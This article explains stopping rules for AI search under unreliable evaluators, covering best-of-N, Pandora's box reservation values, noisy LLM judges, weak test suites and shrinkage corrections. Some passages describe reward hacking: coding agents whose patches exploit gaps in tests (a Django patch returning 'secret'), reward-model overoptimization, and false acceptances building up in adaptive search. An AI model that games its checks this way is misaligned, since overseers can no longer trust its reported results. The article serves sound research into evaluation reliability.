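# When an AI system should stop searching if its own evaluations are unreliable

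## What is a stopping rule, and in what ways can an evaluation be unreliable?

A stopping rule determines whether to continue a search, based on what the searcher has seen so far. Someone selling a house needs one, because waiting another day may bring a better offer but also costs money. The mathematics goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on how many observations a statistician should take before settling a question. According to the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, economists applied the same reasoning to workers looking for jobs in the 1960s.

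An AI system searching for an answer faces the house seller's problem, but it can't see the value of each option as the seller can. A language model that has written forty answers to a hard question has, at best, a score for each from a test or another model, and that score may be wrong. The size and kind of error affect when the system should stop searching.

### One agent, many programs

An AI agent fixing a software bug might write a change to the code (a patch), run tests on the changed program, and then either submit the patch or write another. Each patch is a candidate, meaning one possible answer, plan or design that a search has produced. The tests are the evaluator. In other settings the evaluator might be a reward model (a neural network trained on examples to predict which answers people prefer), a language model acting as judge, or the agent's own opinion of its work. A candidate's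 score is the result the evaluator gives it. Its true value is how good it really is, which here means whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

A verifier is an evaluator that only accepts or rejects a candidate, as a pass/fail test does. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish verifying, which checks each candidate on its own against a standard of correctness, from ranking, which picks the best of several candidates. A search that uses a verifier has an obvious place to stop, the first acceptance, but a search that uses graded scores does not, because the next candidate might always score higher.

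The base sampler produces candidates before any selection. Here it is the language model, given the bug report and starting afresh each time. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N, which means drawing N candidates independently, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this procedure and some related ones. But N has to be chosen in advance, so an agent that finds an excellent patch on the third draw still has to generate and score the rest. With a stopping rule, the number of draws depends on the scores.

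### What the rule may look at

*Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ whose joint distribution the searcher knows, and a payoff $y_n(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for stopping after the first $n$ of them. The stopping rule is the number $N$ of observations after which the search ends. Whether $N = n$ may depend on $X_1, \dots, X_n$ but not on later observations, so the agent cannot use the quality of its eighth patch to decide whether to stop at the seventh.

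Suppose waiting for each offer on the house costs the seller $c$. If refused buyers never come back, a seller who stops at the $n$th offer gets $X_n - nc$. If refused buyers stay willing, the seller gets $\max(X_1, \dots, X_n) - nc$, and the problem has recall. The coding agent has recall because old patches stay on the disk. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats sampling from a language model as a "Pandora's box" problem, which also has recall. The searcher pays to open boxes one at a time and may claim the contents of any open box later.

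In the simplest case, recall has no value. *Applications. Markov Models*, a later chapter of the same textbook, shows that with independent offers from a known distribution and a constant cost, the same rule is optimal with or without recall. The rule is to accept the first offer that meets a fixed threshold, so any offer good enough to go back for would already have ended the search. But recall does guarantee that, when scores are exact, the best candidate so far never gets worse as the search continues, which matters a good deal below.

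The textbook also covers the case where the searcher does not know the payoff $Y_n$ when stopping. Replacing $Y_n$ with its expected value given the observations, $E[Y_n \mid X_1, \dots, X_n]$, does not change the expected return of any stopping rule. The classical theory can therefore handle unreliable scores, provided the searcher knows how scores and true values vary together.

That condition is hard to meet. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, had coding agents write tests for 619 bug-fixing tasks and ran those tests on 82,579 patches they had already sorted into correct and incorrect. The tests from GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches and accepted 50.20% of the correct ones. Suppose an agent with tests like these writes a correct patch one time in five. A pass then raises the probability that the patch is correct from 20% to about 52%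 (counting every incorrect patch that wasn't rejected as a pass). If the agent writes a correct patch only one time in twenty, a pass raises the probability from 5% to about 19%. An agent that doesn't know its own success rate therefore can't tell how likely a passing patch is to be correct.

### How scores go wrong

Scoring a candidate repeatedly reduces some errors but not others. We can write a score as $S = V + b + e$, where $V$ is the true value, $b$ is an error that repeats each time the evaluator scores the same candidate, and $e$ is an error that varies between scorings. Averaging $k$ independent scorings of the same candidate divides the variance of $e$ by $k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

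The changing part is random error, which the JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines as the component of error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Language models show a lot of it when they act as judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which answer in each of 29 pairs was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. For about three pairs in ten the verdict never changed, but for 28% of the pairs more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-trial majority with 95% probability. Yagubyan deliberately picked answers of similar quality, so everyday comparisons are probably steadier. The 50-trial majority is only the verdict the judge gives most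 often, and it may be wrong.

The part that repeats, $b$, is fixed error. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority vote favored the answer shown first in 21 of the 29 pairs. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) reports a similar error in marking students' music analyses. The model marked too severely with one way of prompting and too leniently with another, and taking the median of repeated runs corrected neither.

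Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, write the split out for benchmarks that rely on such judges. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each, and $K$ judges from a panel of $P$, the variance of a model's average score is

$$v_q/n \;+\; v_a/(nm) \;+\; v_r/(nmK) \;+\; (v_j/K)\,(P-K)/(P-1).$$

The first three terms come from differences between questions ($v_q$), differences between answers to one question ($v_a$), and leftover noise ($v_r$). All three shrink toward zero as the number of questions grows. The last term comes from some judges being stricter than others ($v_j$), and only adding judges can reduce it. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 conversational questions, this last term accounted for more than 94% of the variance when one judge scored one answer per question. An error common to every judge does not appear in the formula, because Zhu and colleagues measure each judge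 against the panel's own mean.

The harm from a fixed scoring error depends on the stopping rule. If a judge scores every candidate one point too low, best-of-N still picks the same winner because the order is unchanged, but a rule that stops at the first score above 8 will run too long. An error that favours some candidates over others is worse because it can also change which candidate wins.

A false acceptance is a wrong candidate that a verifier accepts. It is often a fixed error too, because the same tests on the same patch give the same pass again. It deserves a separate name because it makes a search that ends at the first pass stop with a bad patch. Wrongly rejecting a correct patch, by contrast, makes the agent draw a few more candidates, as Stroebl and colleagues point out.

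*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The project's own test tried only one password, which was already text, so it passed 25 patches that would fail on a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues then strengthened the tests across the whole benchmark. Of the 11,041 patches from leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. This percentage is approximate because the new tests may have rejected some correct patches.

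Adding tests never raises the share of wrong programs that are accepted, but it can cause correct programs to be rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra generated tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. Tests that agents write for themselves reject many correct programs. In Lu and colleagues' collection, Claude Fable 5.1's tests accepted 62.19% of the correct patches, more than GPT-5.6-sol's did, but they also accepted more wrong ones. The best configuration reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly on only 9.21% of the tasks.

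In the cases so far, the candidates did not depend on the evaluator. In an adaptive search, new candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones. An agent that reads the output of a failed test and revises its patch is searching adaptively, and it can end up exploiting a gap in the tests without intending to cheat. For example, the Django test checks for the word "secret", so a patch that returns that word whatever the password is would pass. An agent that has seen the test's failure output is much more likely to write such a patch than one that has seen only the bug report.

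Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, study searches of this sort. In one of their experiments, a model proposes eight protein structures per round for 30 rounds, and a program that needs little computation scores them. From the second round on, half of the new proposals are derived from the previous winner. They warn that a verifier can be reliable on isolated candidates and still let false acceptances accumulate once a generator keeps optimising against it. In their simulation of this effect, the score gradually comes to reward a neighbouring wrong target instead of the right one. Hegazy and colleagues put that drift in by hand, so the simulation illustrates the danger but does not measure how common it is. Still, an error rate from independent draws only measures how often the base sampler happens to produce candidates that the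 verifier wrongly accepts, and a search guided by the verifier may produce them far more often.

### Why stop at all

The familiar reason to stop is that another draw takes time and computing power, and at some point the expected improvement no longer justifies them. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives the rule for language-model answers drawn one at a time, which is to stop once the best value so far exceeds the reservation value, the level at which the expected improvement from one more draw only just justifies the time and computing power. If draws took neither and scores were exact, this reason would disappear, because another draw might improve the result and could not worsen it, since recall keeps earlier answers available.

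Drawing more candidates can hurt when scores are unreliable. Suppose scores track true value perfectly except in the top-scoring 5% of the base sampler's output, where the high scores come from a flaw in the evaluator. The chance that the winner comes from that 5% is about 23% with five draws and about 92% with fifty. The winner's score keeps rising with more draws, but its expected true value falls if the candidates in that 5% are bad enough. Khalaf and colleagues observed this rise and fall, called overoptimization, with trained reward models. Verifiers can produce a similar result. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to submitting buggy code, the best number of tries was finite and often below ten, even when computing was free.

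The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, but the candidate that received it may still be better than the one it replaced. An inflated score alone is therefore not a reason to stop. The second reason to stop applies only when further search leads the system to choose a worse candidate.

The two reasons also require different knowledge. To weigh costs, an agent needs to know the cost of a draw and the spread of the scores, both of which it can observe. To anticipate a decline, it would need to know how true value changes among the highest scores. It cannot learn this from scores alone, however many it collects, because the same scores are consistent with quite different true values.

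### What "no ground truth" can mean

Ground truth means the true values used to check the scores. People who say a search lacks ground truth describe quite different situations.

The true values may be missing only at run time. The coding agent cannot know before it submits a patch whether the patch will work, but its makers may have thousands of earlier patches whose outcomes they know. From these they can estimate how scores and true values are related, and then replace an unknown payoff with its expected value, as the textbook does. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the point where the decline begins takes this approach, and it needs a one-time calibration on candidates that have both a score and a true value.

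The system may instead have only a small checked sample from the past. Hegazy and colleagues had 300 labelled runs for each of two protein generators. Each time they tested their stopping rule on a run, they set it using the other 299. They guarantee a limit on the expected share of wrong candidates among those the rule accepts, provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. That is a strong assumption if the agent, the tasks or the evaluator has changed since.

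The hardest case is when the true value is never observed. If an agent writes a program to simulate a process that nobody has measured, for example, it has no record of past successes to learn from. It has to rely on assumptions about the evaluator or on comparisons with other evaluators, which don't reveal errors that the evaluators share.

Even the ground truth in experiments may be unreliable. Lu and colleagues count a patch as correct if it passes the official tests. Hegazy and colleagues count a protein design as correct if AlphaFold 3, a more compute-intensive prediction program, agrees closely enough with it. Both use a better evaluator as a substitute for the truth, and the Django password example shows that official tests can have gaps too.

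An agent that has to decide when to stop without labels therefore has its scores, a cost per draw, and perhaps some assumptions, a second evaluator or a few dozen checked examples. How far can a stopping rule that uses only these limit the damage from a flawed evaluator, and how much does each of them add?

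## When should a searcher stop if every evaluation is exact?

The economic theory of search began with shoppers comparing prices. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, noted that Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same Chevrolet, even after some haggling. Asking another dealer takes time, and each extra quote lowers the expected best price by less than the one before. In his simplest example, half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking two, three or four sellers lowers the expected best price to $2.25, $2.125 or $2.0625, respectively. Stigler advised searching until the cost of one more enquiry equals the expected saving from it.

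Burdett and Judd (1983), in *Equilibrium Price Dispersion*, call this "nonsequential search". The buyer decides beforehand how many sellers to ask, so it is best-of-N with prices in place of scores, and it has the same weakness. If each enquiry costs 10 cents, the best fixed number is three, and the buyer spends $2.425 on average, including the enquiries. But a buyer who hears $2 from the first seller still pays for two more enquiries, even though no seller charges less. Stopping at the first $2 quote takes two enquiries on average and lowers the average total to $2.20.

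Economists soon moved to rules of this second kind. In John McCall's 1970 model of job search, a worker sets a reservation wage and takes the first offer that reaches it. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) then introduced the Pandora's box problem, in which the searcher, Pandora, knows in advance what each box costs to open and the probability distribution of the reward inside. For an AI system with an exact evaluator, each box is a candidate and the reward is its true value.

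### The reservation value

Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, give a short derivation of the solution. Pandora has a reward worth $y$ on the table and one closed box, which costs $c$ to open and contains an unknown value $v$. If she stops, she gets $y$. If she opens the box, she expects

$$E[\max(y, v)] - c \;=\; y + E[\max(v - y, 0)] - c.$$

Opening therefore pays when the expected improvement, $E[\max(v-y,0)]$, is greater than $c$. The expected improvement shrinks as $y$ grows, so the two are equal at a single value $t$:

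$$E[\max(v - t, 0)] = c.$$

This $t$ is the reservation value, or fair cap. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index Excerpt*, gives an equation for the reservation wage in job search that reduces to the same formula when there is no discounting.

Pandora compares the best value in hand with $t$, but that value doesn't affect $t$, which depends only on the cost and the distribution. Her past spending doesn't matter either, because she can't get it back. Nor does it matter how bad the bad outcomes are. Weitzman points out that moving probability around below $t$ leaves $t$ unchanged, since Pandora would ignore any such reward and keep what she had.

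When the boxes are identical, looking only one draw ahead gives the best possible rule. If her best value is below $t$, one more draw is worth making even if she stops right after it. Once her best value is above $t$, neither the next draw nor any later one is worth making, because her best value can never fall.

With an unlimited supply of identical boxes, her expected payoff after costs is exactly $t$. Let $p$ be the probability that a box contains at least $t$. She opens $1/p$ boxes on average, which costs $c/p$. The reward she accepts exceeds $t$ by $c/p$ on average, because the expected improvement over $t$ is $c$ per box and only a fraction $p$ of the boxes contribute to it. This excess cancels the cost of opening the boxes, so $t$ is also the smallest sum she should accept to give up the search.

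Suppose values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 (many modest candidates and progressively fewer good ones) and each draw deducts 0.05 from the payoff. Another draw improves on a candidate worth $t$ by $e^{-t}$ on average, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a stopping threshold of $t = \ln 20$, or about 3.0. One candidate in 20 meets this threshold, so the search takes 20 draws on average, which deducts 1.0. The accepted candidate is worth 4.0 on average, leaving a net payoff of 3.0.

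The winner of best-of-20 is worth only 3.6 on average. Subtracting the same 1.0 for its draws leaves a net payoff of 2.6, and no other fixed number of draws does better. Best-of-N needs about 30 draws to match the stopping rule's average winner of 4.0. The stopping rule does better because the number of draws varies from search to search. One search in twenty ends at the first draw, and about one in twenty continues past the 58th.

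Lowering the cost per draw lengthens the search much more than it improves the result. Halving the cost to 0.025 doubles the expected number of draws to 40 but raises $t$ only to 3.7. As the cost approaches zero, the expected number of draws grows without limit.

### Boxes that differ

Weitzman's main result covers boxes with different costs and contents. Pandora works out $t$ for each box as if it were the only one. She opens the boxes in descending order of $t$ and stops once the best reward she has found exceeds the $t$ of every box still closed.

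Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, work through his example without discounting. Box A costs 15 and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The value of $t$ is 70 for A and 140 for B. Starting with B yields 78 on average and starting with A yields 75, even though opening A alone is worth 62.5 after costs and opening B alone is worth only 28. Starting with B is better because Pandora can skip the cost of opening A if she finds the 240. If she starts with A, she will want to open B whatever she finds, so she always pays for both.

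A box is worth opening early because it might end the search, which only a reward from the upper end of its distribution can do. Weitzman concluded that a searcher should investigate long shots with high payoffs early, even though they are less likely to be the final choice.

Beyhaghi and Cai also describe a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that no other order does better on average. By the definition of $t$, paying $c$ to open a box costs the same, on average, as opening it free and handing over whatever it contains above $t$. On those terms Pandora keeps at most the smaller of $v$ and $t$ from any box, so her average payoff cannot exceed the expected maximum of these capped values. She reaches this limit by opening boxes in descending order of $t$. Any prize above its own box's $t$ is then also above the $t$ of every unopened box, so she stops and keeps it. In the example, the capped values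 are 55 or 70 for A and 0 or 140 for B, and their expected maximum is 78.

If a candidate is worth $R$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, the formula simplifies to $t = R - c/p$, so the searcher should start with the source that has the lowest average cost per success. Suppose a small model fixes a bug one time in ten at 10 cents a try, and a large model fixes it half the time at $1 a try. A success costs $1 on average with the small model and $2 with the large one, so the agent should keep asking the small one.

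That advice depends on the tries being independent, but thirty failures in a row suggest that the small model can't fix the bug. Weitzman assumed independent boxes and warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". When options are related, a searcher can recalculate $t$ for every option after each observation, using a statistical model of how they are related. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) does this for problems such as tuning the settings of a machine-learning system. The method matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of moderate size and difficulty, but the proof of optimality does not extend to related options.

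Olszewski and Weber show that the rule can also fail if Pandora benefits even from rewards she does not keep, as a student benefits from courses outside her final major. An agent that learns from each failed patch is in a similar position.

### Learning the distribution during the search

A system sampling from a language model does not know in advance how its scores on a new prompt will be distributed. Stigler mentioned this problem but left it "for others to explore". It is harder than searching a known distribution because each draw is also evidence about later draws. A score of 8 ends the search if the searcher knows that $t$ is 7. But a searcher who had expected nothing above 5 might take the same 8 as a sign that there are better candidates to find. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that simple reservation prices are still optimal for a large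 class of learning rules.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, replace the unknown $t$ with an optimistic estimate. They call their method UCB Pandora's Box, after the "upper confidence bound" it relies on. It assumes that the scores come from a known family of distributions, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a candidate, score it, and update the best score so far.
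2. From all the scores so far, calculate an upper bound on $t$. The method for calculating it should keep the bound above $t$ throughout the search with a chosen probability, such as 90%.
3. Stop if the best score has reached the bound. Otherwise, draw again.

The algorithm deliberately overestimates the threshold because a threshold that is too high leads to extra draws, whose scores help correct it, while one that is too low ends the search before more evidence can arrive. For exponential scores with mean $\mu$, the threshold is $t = \mu \ln(\mu/c)$, so the algorithm adds a margin to the observed mean and puts the result into this formula. Kalayci and colleagues prove that, while the bounds hold, the expected loss compared with a searcher who knows the distribution is at most on the order of one average score, ignoring logarithmic factors.

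This guarantee is weak for short searches. In the example with mean 1 and cost 0.05, at 90% confidence, the formula inflates the observed mean by half for roughly the first 350 draws. This raises the threshold from 3.0 to about 5.1 once the observed mean has settled near 1. Reaching 5.1 takes about 160 draws, which cost 8 and produce a winner worth about 6. The proof also has a gap at the start. A single exponential draw is less than two thirds of the true mean 49% of the time, and increasing it by half then still gives an estimate below the true mean. The bound therefore can't hold from the first draw with 90% probability.

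The version for language models relies less on the theorem. Reward model scores have very different scales on different prompts, so the system first collects a minimum number of scores for the prompt, transforms them, and fits an exponential curve to the upper half to estimate the 99th percentile. It then rescales the scores so that any response at or above that percentile counts as 1. The system calculates an optimistic $t$ on the new scale and stops if the best response has reached it, so a response in the estimated top 1% always ends the search.

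To test this, Kalayci and colleagues combined 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. Each of the 1,600 combinations had 960 scored responses, which they shuffled 100 times to remove the effect of order. For all but the lowest quality targets, the adaptive rule needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same average quality, and it saved most at the highest targets. A 35% saving is close to that in the exponential example (20 draws instead of 30), where the searcher knew the distribution. When both methods used the same average number of responses, the adaptive rule's chosen response scored higher in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings. But "quality" here is the reward model's own score on the new scale, so the experiment measures how few responses the rule needs to find high scores.

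A Bayesian searcher starts with a belief about the distribution of scores and revises it after each one. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. After three draws, it calculates how many standard deviations the best score lies above the mean. It then looks up the expected gain from continuing in a precomputed table that accounts for the number of draws left in the budget, and stops if the gain is no greater than the cost. The search ends at once if the scores are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.91, because they barely differ, but continues if they are scattered between −0.5 and 0.85.

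They also checked the final answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones, not just their scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the rule drew an average of 6.5 answers per problem instead of 32, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%. With the weaker Llama-3.2-3B, it drew 15.8, and accuracy fell from 33.4% to 32.8%. So most of the 32 draws improved accuracy only slightly.

### Searching without probabilities

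Both methods need an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, ask what a searcher should do without one. Their searcher minimises her largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between her payoff and that of someone who knew what was in every box.

Suppose a searcher has one box, which costs 1 to open and contains either 10 or nothing. Opening it wastes 1 if it is empty, and leaving it closed forgoes 9 if it is full. If she opens it with probability 0.9, her expected regret is 0.9 whether the box is full or empty. Any other probability would raise her expected regret in one of those cases.

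With several boxes, the worst case is a single prize in one of them. As under Weitzman's rule, the searcher should start with the box that has the highest probability of a prize per unit of cost. But Weitzman's stopping rule fails, because finding a box empty makes the prize more likely to be in one of the others, which can justify continuing when the rule would end the search.

Finding one prize among $n$ boxes of equal cost takes $(n+1)/2$ openings on average. If the prize is worth 10 and each opening costs 1, the expected cost exceeds the prize once there are 20 or more boxes. Auster and Che show that in such cases, as the costs of the boxes become equal, the probability that the searcher begins falls to zero. They find the same result when she knows that the rewards are independent and identically distributed.

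Repeated sampling from one model is a search among very many boxes of equal cost, so a developer who followed this criterion would often not start. That seems too cautious for most uses of language models. Developers usually have scores from thousands of earlier prompts, which show whether good answers are as rare as in the worst case. The criterion makes more sense for a new kind of task with no such record.

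### When waiting is expensive

Drawing answers one at a time saves computing power but can waste time, because a server can generate many at once. When Wan and colleagues drew answers in batches of four, the search ran 2.3 times as fast and used 17.2 answers on average instead of 15.8.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (November 2026), build the waiting time into the stopping rule. Their system draws one batch and measures how long it took, then decides whether to draw a second and how large to make it. It measures each response by the share $u$ of the model's other responses to the prompt that it beats. If the best response so far stands at $u$, then $N$ more draws raise the expected standing of the best by

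$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

For a response that beats 95% of the others, 20 more draws add about 0.019. Suppose we subtract 0.0005 on this scale for each draw and 0.001 for each second of waiting. If we expect the second batch to take 5 seconds, we subtract 0.015, so it is worth drawing. If the first batch was slow and we expect the second to take 10 seconds, we subtract 0.020, which is more than the draws add, so the searcher should stop. A slow server therefore lowers the threshold for stopping.

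In tests on stored scores with simulated delays, the rule's benefit depended heavily on the server. Savings are relative to best-of-40 at the same average standing. When waiting carried no penalty, the rule saved 10.1% of the responses. It would have saved 25.0% if the distribution of scores had been known. When waiting was heavily penalized and larger batches took proportionally longer, the rule cut the combined penalty for computing and waiting by 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a rule that didn't use the measured delay. When batch size had no effect on the delay, neither rule saved more than about half a percent.

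### When the score is not the value

All these rules treat a candidate's score as its value. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a systematically miscalibrated reward model could make their rule stop at the wrong time. The reservation value is especially sensitive to such errors because it depends only on the upper end of the distribution, where a rare flaw in the evaluator looks the same as a rare excellent candidate. Even random error tends to raise the reservation value because it spreads the scores out.

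Suppose that in the exponential example 1% of candidates are worthless but exploit a flaw that gives them a score of 10. A searcher who knows the distribution of scores perfectly, but doesn't know about the flaw, calculates a reservation value of 5.4 instead of 3.0. The search takes about 70 draws on average and ends with a worthless candidate 70% of the time. The searcher expects a net payoff of 5.4 but gets about −1.5. Best-of-20 picks a worthless candidate only 18% of the time and nets about 1.9.

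The stopping rule chooses a worthless candidate as often with 70 draws as best-of-N would with about 120. The rule needs fewer draws than best-of-N to find high scores, and for the same reason it needs fewer to find the evaluator's errors.

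## How does random error in the scores move the stopping point?

Random error makes the highest score in a search too high on average, even if the evaluator's scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes the estimate gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. With thirty such options, the average shortfall is about 2.

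The chosen candidate's score tends to overstate its true value. It scores at least as high as the truly best candidate and its true value is no higher, so its error must be at least as large. The truly best candidate's error averages zero, because errors don't affect which candidate is truly best. The chosen candidate's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors ever change the choice.

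The disappointment shrinks when the candidates' true values are far apart, because errors then seldom decide the choice. If three true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the searcher picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these numbers. The original simulation contained a mistake and gave an average disappointment of only 0.22 for a spacing of one.

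### Shrinking the scores

The remedy is to combine each score with what the searcher believed beforehand. A candidate's posterior mean is its expected true value given both. If true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are normal with variance $s^2$, then

$$E[V \mid S] = \mu + \lambda (S - \mu), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

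Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the average. If the errors vary as much as the true values, $\lambda$ is one half, so a score 2 points above average becomes an estimate 1 point above average.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) had to make a large correction of this kind in *SAGE*. Their system rewrites the instructions given to a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, it tested up to three new versions on real users for about 48 hours. The developers then adopted the version with the largest measured gain in users returning the next day, if it beat the current one and passed safety checks. The measured gains compound to an improvement of 29.4%, or 13.2% after shrinkage. The correction is so large because a typical test had a standard error of 3.05 percentage points, while the true effects of the new versions had an estimated standard deviation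 of only 1.88. Next-day returns across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the shrunken figure, but that comparison had no control group.

Shrinkage can also change which candidate looks best, but only if the scores differ in error variance. The winner of the eighth round had a measured gain of 6.53%, and the winner of the fifth had 5.12%. But the fifth-round test was more precise, and after shrinkage its winner was slightly ahead, at 2.56% against 2.53%.

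*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the searcher needs no further correction for having picked the winner if the candidates come from the population that the prior describes and the choice depends only on their scores. The posterior mean already takes the winning score into account, so knowing that it won adds no information. The paper contrasts this with a company that tests a single product change several times and keeps only the results that pass, which do need a further correction. An agent that reruns an unreliable test on one patch and records only the passes also needs to correct its results.

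The correction for random error does not require labels. *SAGE* quotes a more general result, Tweedie's formula, which holds for normal errors whatever the distribution of true values:

$$E[V \mid S = y] = y + s^2 \, \frac{d}{dy} \log f(y).$$

Here $f$ is the density of the scores. In the upper tail, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula reduces the score. A system can estimate $f$ from the scores it has collected, and it can estimate $s^2$ by scoring some candidates repeatedly. The slope is hardest to estimate among the highest scores, where there are few observations and where the system usually decides to stop. Repeated scoring also misses errors that are the same each time a candidate is scored, so the formula treats them as differences in true value.

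The prior matters most for extreme scores. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and a candidate scores 10 points above average. The normal formula reduces this to 5. The method that Mudd and colleagues built for Meta reduces it only to 9.6, because it allows for a few product changes with very large effects. That assumption is wrong for an evaluator that makes rare, very large errors.

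### The reservation value with noisy scores

A searcher who knows how scores relate to true values can still use Weitzman's rule, treating the posterior mean as the prize in each box. Posterior means vary less than true values do (their variance is $\lambda\tau^2$ instead of $\tau^2$), so another draw is less likely to produce a large improvement.

Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each draw subtracts 0.05 from the payoff. With exact scores, the reservation value is 1.26 and the search takes 9.6 draws on average. If the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, each posterior mean is half the score, the reservation value falls to 0.77, and the search takes 7.2 draws on average. The reservation value is also the expected payoff after subtracting for draws, so the errors lower that payoff by about 0.49.

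An option needs a raw score of 1.53 to have a posterior mean of 0.77. The searcher should therefore set a higher threshold than the 1.26 it would use with exact scores, but still expect to stop sooner, because noisy scores are more spread out and reach 1.53 more often than exact scores reach 1.26.

A searcher who mistakes the spread of the scores for the spread of true values adjusts in the opposite direction and calculates a reservation value of 2.00. The search then takes 12.8 draws on average, and the searcher expects a net payoff of 2.00 but gets 0.68. The table repeats the calculation for larger errors.

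| Standard deviation of the error | Correct beliefs: score needed | Draws | Net payoff | Trusting raw scores: draws | Payoff expected | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 9.6 | 1.26 | 9.6 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 7.2 | 0.77 | 12.8 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 5.0 | 0.38 | 18.9 | 3.61 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 3.8 | 0.20 | 25.5 | 5.56 | −0.59 |

In the second row, the trusting searcher's disappointment (1.32) is much larger than its loss from searching badly (0.09). On average, it accepts a better candidate than a searcher with correct beliefs does (1.32 against 1.13), but the improvement doesn't make up for the extra draws. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates the bias in a winner's estimated value from the regret of making a poor choice, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants to reduce.

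Ignoring noise doesn't always prolong a search. Someone who knows the true distribution can calculate the exact-score threshold of 1.26, apply it to the noisy scores, and stop after 5.3 draws on average with a net of 0.75, almost as much as the best possible rule gives. But a system that learns its threshold from the scores themselves, as the adaptive rules for language models do, can estimate the spread of true values only from those noisy scores, so random error tends to make it search too long.

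### Why more free candidates do no harm if beliefs are correct

In all these examples, the harm from searching too long comes from the resources that the draws use. If draws use no resources and the searcher's beliefs are correct, an extra candidate can't make the expected result worse.

Let $M_n$ be the highest posterior mean after $n$ candidates, which is the true value the searcher expects to get by stopping there. The next score may change the searcher's opinion of earlier candidates as well as introducing a new one. But correct beliefs don't drift in a predictable direction. Averaged over everything the next score might be, each earlier candidate's new posterior mean equals its present one. Writing $F_n$ for everything seen up to candidate $n$, we have

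$$E[M_{n+1} \mid F_n] \;\ge\; \max_{i \le n} E\big[\,E[V_i \mid F_{n+1}] \,\big|\, F_n\big] \;=\; \max_{i \le n} E[V_i \mid F_n] \;=\; M_n.$$

The inequality holds because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, and because the searcher can ignore the new candidate.

The proof assumes only that the searcher has correct beliefs about the errors and the candidates, and picks the candidate with the highest posterior mean. The errors needn't be random, small or independent. The candidates can be related, and new ones can even depend on earlier scores. So if the true value of the chosen candidate falls on average as a free search goes on, either the searcher's beliefs are wrong or it isn't picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean. A single search can still turn out worse for having continued, because the result concerns averages.

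Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest raw score, without correcting for error. This does no harm when a higher score always means a higher posterior mean, as with normal errors of equal variance. When true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner of 2 draws has an average score of 0.80 and an average true value of 0.40. These averages rise to 2.18 and 1.09 with 10 draws, and to 3.55 and 1.77 with 100. The gap between score and true value grows with more draws, but the winner's average true value also rises.

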